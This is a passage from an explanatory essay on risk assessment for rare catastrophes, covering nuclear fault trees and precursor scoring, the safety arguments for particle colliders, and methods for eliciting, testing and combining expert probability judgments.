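0.1 × 0.00108 ≈ 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000 a year

That is eleven times the first answer, although neither generator has become less reliable. A third identical generator would divide the first answer by 100 but barely change the second, because the bad fuel would stop all three.

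Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safety systems at once. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned about 1,600 cables, disabling many safety systems. The operators kept the core cool by improvising with other pumps. The fire exposed a weakness in simple fault trees, which treat systems as separate even when they share a cable room. It also showed that people can rescue a plant in ways that no fault tree includes. At Fukushima, the common cause was the tsunami, which knocked out nearly all the emergency generators.

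### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the first attempt to do this for whole nuclear plants. The government began the study in 1972 to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act. The study estimated one meltdown in every 20,000 years of running a reactor. The risk implied by insurers' premiums later proved more accurate than this official figure.

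The NRC announced the results with great confidence. Its press release put the annual chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion. After critics attacked the study and a senior congressman complained about its summary, the NRC appointed a review panel in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel included both critics and defenders of the study.

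In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's meltdown estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty, but could not say by how much. The study had too little data on many failures, used some statistical methods that were wrong, and dealt poorly with failures that had a common cause. The panel was not convinced that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Reviewers had also struggled to check the calculations because the study was hard to follow. Most readers saw only its executive summary, which played down both the uncertainty and the harm an accident could do.

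The panel also asked whether the study had missed any important route to a meltdown. No tree can list every route, so the practical test is whether the missing ones would add much to the estimated probability of a meltdown. In the three years since publication, nobody had found one that would double it. This reassured some members, but others still worried that one would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, doubted that such a method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the operating record alone could prove.

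In a January 1979 policy statement, the NRC accepted the criticisms, withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But the panel had called the method sound, and the NRC said it supported using it more widely.

Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its normal water supply failed, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had named small leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and rules still did not reflect this finding. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, WASH-1400 regained its credibility because it had identified the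 weaknesses behind the accident.

The accident supported WASH-1400's ranking of dangers much more than its estimate of the total risk of a meltdown. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* had defended that estimate as cautious, arguing that it was most likely twelve times too high, which would mean one meltdown every 240,000 reactor-years instead of every 20,000. American commercial plants had run for only about 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident. The chance of a meltdown that early was about 2.5% on WASH-1400's figure and only 0.2% on the lower one. One accident cannot establish a rate, but this one made it hard to believe that WASH-1400 had overestimated the risk.

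### Scoring near misses

In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. The core survived because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, but the lesson was not passed on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

Lewis and colleagues had urged the NRC to analyse such precursors, and it began doing so systematically in 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks events by their conditional core damage probability, the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. In the example above, suppose the grid fails, generator A fails, and generator B works. If the generators are independent, this probability is B's failure rate, 1%. If they share the fuel problem, A's failure makes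 B's more likely, and the probability is about 11%.

When a fault is found without an emergency, analysts calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC counts the fault as a precursor if the increase was at least 1 in a million. One precursor in 2024 was an emergency generator fault at the North Anna plant in Virginia, which the NRC treated as lasting 93 days.

These scores provide more information than an accident count when no accident has occurred. By the rule of three, a thousand reactor-years without a meltdown rule out only rates above about 1 in 333 per reactor-year. Suppose those years also contain 50 precursors with an average score of 1 in 500. The scores add up to 0.1 expected meltdowns, which suggests a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The first study of this kind, published in 1982, covered the years from 1969 to 1979 and implied a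 serious accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years. Three Mile Island accounted for a large part of that rate, which the industry thought much too high. Even so, the result cast doubt on an earlier study's estimate of one every 20,000 reactor-years.

The scores can be no more reliable than the trees used to calculate them, and an event on a route that nobody has thought of may get no score. But precursors are common enough to test parts of a model. If a model predicts a certain fault once a century and it occurs five times in a decade, the model is wrong, and engineers can find that out before a meltdown. The NRC still does this work, and released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June.

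### Letting nature run the experiment

Particle colliders smash atomic fragments together at almost the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up on Long Island in 2000 and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that a collision might destroy the Earth. It might make a black hole that swallowed the planet, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. It might also tip empty space into a more stable state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path.

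Nobody can draw a useful fault tree for these disasters, because there are no failure rates to put in it. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. The most energetic ones produce collisions of more than 100 trillion electronvolts, while the LHC was designed for 14 trillion. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, has estimated that cosmic rays have already produced as many collisions on Earth as about a million LHC programmes would. By the rule of three, the Earth's survival would then limit the risk from one LHC programme to about 3 in a million, and counting collisions on stars makes the limit far lower.

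The argument from cosmic rays has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is standing still, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and may pass through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. A planet could therefore survive billions of black holes made by cosmic rays and still be vulnerable to one made in a collider.

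Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, tried to close this gap by assuming the worst at each step. Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost instantly, so they assumed that it would not. An electrically charged one made by a cosmic ray would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both are still here, so they assumed that the black holes lose their charge. (They knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole loses its charge but does not evaporate.)

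The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity over short distances. How fast they would grow depends on how far this stronger gravity reaches. If it reaches less than about 200 ångströms, a few hundred times the size of an atom, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's lifetime to do noticeable damage, but if it reaches further, the damage might come sooner.

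A white dwarf is a burnt-out star with about the mass of the Sun packed into the size of the Earth, and a heavy one is dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. The black hole would then consume the star about 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. Cosmic rays should have made many such black holes on white dwarfs by now, yet astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old. Giddings and Mangano concluded that their survival rules out any reach above about 15 ångströms. Together, the arguments from slow growth and from old white dwarfs cover every case, with a wide overlap.

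Some white dwarfs are too light to stop a black hole, and others have magnetic fields that drain energy from incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable white dwarfs. Neutron stars are far denser, but their magnetic fields are also far stronger. However, a cosmic ray could hit a neighbouring star and make a neutral black hole there, which could fly through the magnetic field into the neutron star. That argument depends on what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of, which was uncertain, so the neutron stars provided support but not proof. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

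### How low a limit has to be

The physicists who carried out the earlier safety studies for RHIC had been less careful about what their limits meant. One group used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of a strangelet disaster was at most 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this limit by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. The group's head called this multiplication "absurd".

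The experiment would kill 120 people on average only if the risk were as high as the limit, which is the highest risk that the evidence allows. Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. But anyone who relies on the limit alone has to be willing to run a risk that large, and no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. The same group had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their limit, running it that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

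A second group had said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, it withdrew those words and said that it relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking strangelets impossible. As far as Kent knew, nobody asked the government to approve the experiment again based on the revised argument.

Kent suggested borrowing a standard from British radiation policy, which tolerated about a 1-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that might kill five people. For an accident that would kill everyone, the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year. Kent acknowledged that an experiment's benefits might justify a somewhat higher risk. His standard is so strict that hardly anyone could prove a new activity meets it. His complaint about the RHIC studies doesn't depend on that standard, because it is that their writers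 judged the risk limits safe without considering how many expected deaths those limits allowed.

### The problem of having survived

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when nobody could have observed a bad one. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed. Even if cosmic disasters destroyed nearly every planet within a few million years, the few remaining observers would all see a past without such a disaster. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of low risk than the rule of three implies.

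Other planets and stars, including the white dwarfs, provide good evidence that mostly avoids this problem, because people would still be here to notice if Mars had become a black hole. The change in empty space is harder to assess, since it would arrive at the speed of light, without warning. Tegmark and Bostrom argued that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck their region. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and from this they calculated that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years. They then assumed that dangerous collisions occur in nature at least a thousand times as often as in colliders, and calculated that the risk from colliders is below 1 in 10^12 a year.

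Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that the date of the Earth's formation is no evidence of how likely most disasters are. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet before it forms, so a planet that forms late has the same chance of lasting the next 4 billion years as one that formed early. This is true of asteroids and strangelets, but a change in empty space would ruin a region whether or not planets had formed there, so the argument from the Earth's age still works for the one disaster for which it is most needed. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. The factor of a thousand was itself uncertain, and could be as low as ten under the most cautious assumptions.

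### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of doubt into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is right. Suppose that this is 1 in a billion, that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance if it is. The first term is about 1 in a billion and the second is 1 in a million. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a better calculation that lowered the report's figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total. (The same sum raised the flood risk in *Lliuya v. RWE* from 1% to 2.3%. It matters far more when the original estimate is tiny.)

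A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. The 2-in-100-million limit for RHIC took about 30 steps to derive, and if each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. Experts also make large mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

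The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An error in a calculation about white dwarfs, for example, would not make the LHC dangerous. The table varies only this figure.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1 billion |

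Ord and colleagues reply that few people have any idea how likely disaster is if the safety argument is flawed, and that anyone who wants to use a tiny probability has to argue for it. For the LHC, they supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume that it was.

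One can reasonably argue for a lower number. Even if the white dwarf argument failed completely, a disaster would still require that extra dimensions of the right kind exist, that the LHC could produce black holes, that those black holes don't evaporate, and that they have some way to lose their charge. If each of these had a 1-in-10 chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.01%. Most physicists would consider that too high. The LHC has also been colliding protons since 2009, and its detectors have found no sign of black holes.

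But arguments, like generators, can fail together. Several of these steps depend on the same incomplete understanding of gravity, and a mistake in that understanding might undermine more than one of them. Separate lines of argument protect against error only to the extent that their assumptions, data and authors differ.

Ord and colleagues' method also needs a limit. Otherwise it would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so is perfectly safe. They answer that there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding it. The formula is useful when someone has described a specific way a disaster could happen and the argument for ruling it out is long and complicated.

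### The collider lawsuits

No court has ruled on this science. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case, *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, for lack of jurisdiction, because the United States had paid for only a small part of the machine and did not control it. In 2010 the appeals court called the fear speculative, and its decision ended the case. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with legal immunity in Switzerland and France, where the collider lies. Germany's Constitutional Court refused to hear a complaint in 2010. It held that even someone who alleges the destruction of the Earth must explain coherently how the experiment could cause it.

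A judge who reached the science would have trouble finding a neutral expert. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, notes that about half the world's particle physicists use CERN. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its own theory division. One senior CERN physicist called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", and another said CERN told its officials to describe the risk as zero instead of very small.

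The official reasons for believing that colliders were safe had also changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams calculated that the LHC might. CERN then relied on the argument that any black holes would evaporate, until a respected theorist questioned whether they would. It later commissioned the work that led to the white dwarf argument.

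Johnson is a law professor, and he doubts that judges can settle such disputes by checking the physics. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he proposed that they ask four questions that do not require a physics degree:

- Could the underlying theory be defective?
- Could the scientific work contain mistakes?
- Could the experts have been too credulous, or neglected something?
- Could their interests or loyalties have influenced them?

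In the later work he adds that judges should trust simple arguments more than complicated ones, because complicated arguments leave more room for convenient choices. Judges should also compare what experts say about their own experiment with what they say elsewhere. His example is the physicist Lisa Randall, who warned that financial experts had ignored unlikely disasters and had conflicts of interest, but was content to rely on physicists about the LHC. Randall admitted that she did not quite know how to resolve this.

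Courts are well suited to these questions because they assess witnesses every day. The answers can help a judge decide how much to trust a safety argument, and so help estimate P(not A). But they provide almost no information about P(X|not A), and a judge who relied on them alone could end up blocking any experiment that only its own specialists understand. The changing explanations are also less damning than they look. Critics found weak points and CERN's physicists responded with a stronger argument, as should happen in scientific review, even if the people doing it were sure of the answer from the start.

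The better remedy is to change who checks the safety case. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent proposed appointing a second team to find flaws in it, and Ord and colleagues recommend the same. Kent also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part, and everyone to agree on an acceptable level of risk long before the machine was ready to switch on.

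## How expert judgment is elicited, tested and combined

Analysts usually ask experts to estimate failure probabilities in a fault tree when nobody has the data, and to estimate the probability that a safety argument is wrong, which the formula of Ord and colleagues requires. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. Some versions also test the experts on questions with known answers to find out whether to trust their stated probabilities, but an unprecedented harm may be nothing like the test questions.

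### The steps of an elicitation

The team running an elicitation first chooses the experts. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, estimated how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets might raise sea level. The team looked for researchers who had recently published on the subject, and avoided inviting several from the same group. In their experience, six experts is about the minimum, and having more than 20 adds little. Of the 31 they invited, 22 took part, four could not attend and five did not wish to. Later steps cannot correct for the difference if people who decline hold different views from those who accept.

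The team then writes the questions. Each needs a single meaning and an answer that someone could check, at least in principle. Such questions are hard to write. When Bamber and colleagues asked how much ice would flow into the sea, 18 experts counted only ice that would raise the sea level, but four also counted ice that was already displacing seawater. One of the four had a high weight in the final results, so Bamber's team had to adjust that expert's answers using an ice-sheet model. It also discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the definitions.

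Next, the experts practise expressing uncertainty in numbers. For each quantity, they usually give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They write down their first answers privately, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, the experts gave their estimates confidentially to an independent facilitator, and the researchers presented individual answers without names.

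In many elicitations the experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers. Finally the team combines the answers and publishes the result, preferably with each expert's figures and reasons. Without the individual figures, a reader can't tell whether an average of 10% means that everyone said about 10% or that half the experts said 1% and half said 19%.

The table compares four well-known protocols. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and SHELF is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. SSHAC is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which designed it in 1997 for the NRC and others.

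| Protocol | First answers | Discussion | Final result | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Private questionnaire | Anonymous written comments over several rounds | Usually the median of the last round | Spread of the last answers |
| IDEA | Private | Facilitated, with everyone's answers on view | Average of private second answers | Individual answers |
| SHELF | Private | Facilitated workshop | One distribution that the group agrees on | Written record of the discussion |
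| SSHAC | A small team reviews data and models | Workshops where scientists defend rival models | The team's weighted set of models | Rival models, each with a weight |

Delphi prevents a forceful speaker from dominating, but experts may move towards the median just because it is the median, and agreement reached that way is not evidence of accuracy. SHELF allows much better discussion, but a persuasive expert who is wrong can sway the group more easily. The group is asked to agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the debate, which is easier than agreeing on what each member believes. In IDEA, experts also discuss the question, but they answer privately afterwards.

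The process designed by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) requires a small team to represent every technically defensible view in the field, including views its members reject, while a panel of reviewers observes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed this because two studies in the 1980s had produced very different average earthquake risks for the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. In one of them, a single expert's model of ground shaking had dominated the average. The committee concluded that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

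### Cooke's classical model

A careful procedure does not show whether the experts are any good. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to test them in the 1980s. In his "classical model", experts answer calibration questions as well as the questions of interest. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. One food-safety panel had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

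An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The calibration score measures how far the actual shares differ from these. If s is the share of true answers that fell in a bin and p is the share that should have, the divergence between them is:

I = Σ s × ln(s/p), summed over the four bins

With N questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × I.

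Suppose Anna answers ten questions and the true answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across her bins:

I = 2 × [0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)] ≈ 0.751

2N × I = 20 × 0.751 ≈ 15.0, which gives a calibration score of about 0.002

Six of the ten answers fell outside her 90% ranges, when only about one should have. For Ben, the numbers of answers in the four intervals were 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives a 2N × I of 0.89 and a score of about 0.83.

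The score is a p-value. If Anna's ranges were right, a result at least this far from the expected one would occur about 0.2% of the time. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely, by chance, to score anywhere between 0 and 1, so the difference between 0.4 and 0.8 means very little.

An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards informativeness. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The informativeness score is Σ p × ln(p/r), averaged over the questions, where p is the probability assigned to a bin and r is the share of the extended interval that the bin covers. On an interval from 0 to 100, values of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, while values of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23.

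weight ∝ calibration × informativeness, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff

If Anna always gives ranges like the first and Ben like the second, her weight is about 0.002 and his is about 0.19. Ben gets 99% of the total weight, even though Anna's ranges are a third as wide. The cutoff encourages honesty because with it experts can maximise their expected long-run score only by stating what they believe. The theory does not determine where the cutoff should be, so analysts usually try each possible value and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the best score.

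Most experts do badly on tests of calibration. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) reanalysed 45 published studies and found that 75% of 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If all of them were well calibrated, only about 5% would score that low.

Part of this may be unfair to the experts, because the formula assumes that the questions are independent. If eight questions ask about terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, one worldwide surge could make an expert wrong on all of them. Calleo examined three studies with such questions and estimated that 18 to 21 such questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Halving the effective number of questions would raise Anna's score from 0.002 to about 0.06. Doing the same for all 45 studies would lower the share of experts scoring below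 0.05 from 75% to 53%, which is still a lot of overconfidence.

### Whether performance weights help

The simplest alternative to weighting experts by performance is to weight them equally. In an early comparison by Cooke and Goossens, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens judged the weights using the same formula and questions that had produced them.

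A fairer test calculates the weights from some of the calibration questions and checks them on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that early results were mixed. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the sample to 40.

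Cooke objects that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, so the combined forecast for the missing tail falls to 32%.

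Colson and Cooke calculated experts' weights from every possible set of about 80% of the questions and tested those weights on the remaining questions. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the sample to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights scored better in 42 of them, and their combined score was 63% higher on average.

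This is good evidence that the weights help, but the improvement came from narrower ranges. Calibration on the held-back questions was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Someone planning for the most likely outcomes may accept that for a much more precise forecast, but the wider ranges from equal weights may be safer for someone worried about an extreme outcome. The tests can't show which weighting is better for extreme outcomes, because a study with ten calibration questions holds back only two for each test.

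Differences between experts reflect more than luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, about 2 or 3 of the 49 real panels would have had an average calibration score higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, but 20 did. They estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that performance weights are uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored the public data on how experts perform. The data support him on average. He co-wrote the comparisons of 33 and 49 studies, but a 2014 paper by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani also found a significant advantage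 for performance weights across 62 studies. Bolger and Rowe's objection is stronger against any single study, where the weights may depend on a few questions.

### Does the skill carry over to an event nobody has seen?

The ice-sheet elicitation is a good test of how useful the method can be. Bamber and colleagues held two-day workshops in the United States and Britain in 2018. The experts answered 16 calibration questions, then estimated snowfall, melting and ice flow for each ice sheet up to 2300.

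Among the 20 experts whose answers the team kept, calibration scores ranged from 0.52 to about 1 in 70 million. The usual way of setting a minimum score would have left only two experts with any weight. The team lowered the minimum to 0.01 to include a wider range of views. Eight experts then had weight, though the top two still held 58% of it. If the world warms by 5°C by 2100, the combined median forecast is that the ice sheets will raise sea level by 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. When the expansion of warmer water and the melting of other glaciers are included, there is a 5% chance that the total rise will be more than 2 metres.

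The choice of weights affected the forecast. In a simpler version of the calculation, which treated the ice sheets as independent, the median was 81 centimetres with all 20 experts weighted equally and 51 centimetres with only the top two. Cooke and colleagues tested how stable the weights would have been under the usual cutoff by recalculating them from every possible set of 13 of the 16 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. With the lower cutoff, the combined forecast remained reasonably well calibrated when any one question was removed.

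There are reasons to think that skill on calibration questions carries over to the questions of interest. Both kinds of question require experts to know the limits of their knowledge, and the shuffling test suggests that some people are consistently better at this. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical college were better calibrated and more informative on technical questions than their students. The US and European ice-sheet panels also produced similar medians, although both had read the same research.

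The calibration questions concern things that scientists have measured, whereas nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 until then. One question from an earlier ice-sheet study asked how much ice Iceland's nine main ice caps gained or lost in 2009–10. An expert could answer that well without knowing whether tall Antarctic ice cliffs will collapse in a much warmer world, which was one of the main uncertainties in 2018. If the whole field has misunderstood that process, even the best-calibrated glaciologist is likely to be wrong.

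The questions also test only moderately rare outcomes. A well-calibrated expert should expect one or two of 16 answers to fall outside the 90% ranges. By the rule of three, an analyst checking someone's 1-in-1,000 estimates would need about 3,000 such questions without the event happening. Three values per question don't determine what the expert thinks about outcomes rarer than 1 in 20, so the analyst has to assume a shape for the tail. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* found that projections of Antarctica's contribution depended considerably on that assumption.

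A bad score is therefore more useful than a good one. If an expert's 90% ranges miss most of the known answers, there is little reason to trust their ranges for the unknown ones. A good score removes one reason for distrust but does not show that the expert understands the new mechanism.

A good score on test questions is weaker evidence of an expert's judgment about a harm when the questions are less similar to that harm. The Brexit researchers tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking about future ones, so the quantity was the same and only the circumstances were new. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends structured elicitation with calibration for AI. Questions about benchmark scores or reported incidents are easy to write, but those scores and incidents resemble an AI catastrophe much less than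 Iceland's ice caps resemble Greenland's.

### Combining widely different estimates

If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and another at 1 in 100,000, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. The median is the same because there are only two experts. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, an analyst converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the square root (or the nth root for n experts), and converts the result back to a probability.

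| Rule | 10% and 1 in 100,000 | After a third expert also says 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5% | 3.3% |
| Median | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1 in 950 | 1 in 4,500 |

Adding the third expert lowers the median 5,000-fold but the arithmetic mean by only a third. Taking the geometric mean of odds instead of probabilities avoids an inconsistency. If two experts give an event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the geometric mean is about 0.1. The geometric mean of their probabilities that the event does not happen is also about 0.1, but the two results should add up to 1.

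The right rule for combining experts' probabilities depends on why the experts disagree. If they hold rival theories that are equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean gives the correct probability. This is usually the case for poorly understood disasters, so one credible warning should keep the combined figure fairly high. But one alarmist among ten experts can also raise it to nearly 10%. If the experts are all making noisy estimates of the same thing, and tend to be wrong by a factor (such as ten times too high or too low), the geometric mean of odds is better. However, it falls to zero if even one expert says the disaster is impossible.

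The median is hardest for one extreme expert to manipulate, but it ignores a well-informed minority. When rules for combining estimates give answers as far apart as 5% and 1 in 950, the team should publish the separate estimates and find out what the experts disagree about, which no formula can determine.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can also mislead. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, report that forecasts averaged this way would fail a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each possible value instead gives weight to both ranges. It can also improve the central estimate. When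 48 experts answered the salmonella question, the average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true figure of 200.

### Shared evidence and shared interests

Every averaging rule can go wrong when experts have different evidence. Suppose two engineers start from a 1% chance that a dam is unsafe, and each finds a separate, independent warning sign that raises the chance to 10%. Any average of their answers is 10%. But each sign multiplies the odds by 11, so together they multiply the odds by 121, which raises the chance to about 55%. This is a good argument for having experts discuss their evidence before anyone combines their numbers.

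Experts often share so much evidence that a large panel adds little. If the errors of 20 experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates reduces the error only about as much as averaging the estimates of two independent experts.

The quantities that experts estimate can also depend on one another, as the failures of two generators do when both run on the same bad fuel. Bamber and colleagues therefore asked experts, for example, how likely one process was to exceed its 95% value if another had exceeded its own. In a training example with ten quantities, ignoring their tendency to be extreme together made a total with a 1-in-1,000 chance appear to have a 1-in-800-billion chance. For the year 2300, with 5°C of warming, the experts' answers about dependence raised the 95% value for all three ice sheets combined from 8.2 to 9.7 metres.

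Calibration scores offer little protection against conflicts of interest. An engineer whose employer wants a licence can answer every calibration question honestly, earn a high weight, and then understate the risk on which the licence depends, because only the calibration answers will be checked. The WHO's cancer agency lets scientists with conflicts of interest contribute knowledge but not vote on whether a substance causes cancer. Excluding such experts from an elicitation can mean losing needed expertise, since the people who best understand a new technology often work for the companies building it. Publishing experts' answers under their names discourages them from slanting those answers, but it also makes it harder for them to contradict an employer.

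### How agencies have used the numbers

The US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted its analysts' probabilities in 1976 but abandoned them a few years later because nobody could show that they were accurate, according to Cooke and colleagues. The effort involved is another obstacle. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call Cooke's method "fairly demanding", and Cooke and colleagues think the hardest part is finding analysts who can explain it to officials, who must then explain it to their superiors.

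European authorities tested the method before adopting it for nuclear accident models. They had two teams recruit different experts and run the same elicitation separately, and the results largely agreed. This showed that the answer did not depend much on who ran the process, but it did not show that the answer was correct. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on the procedure developed by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), and after Fukushima it told nuclear plants in the western United States to use that procedure when reassessing their earthquake risk.

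In 2006 the EPA asked 12 experts how strongly fine soot affects death rates. It then listed the benefits of a stricter limit separately for each expert, so readers could see whether the case for the rule depended on which expert they believed.

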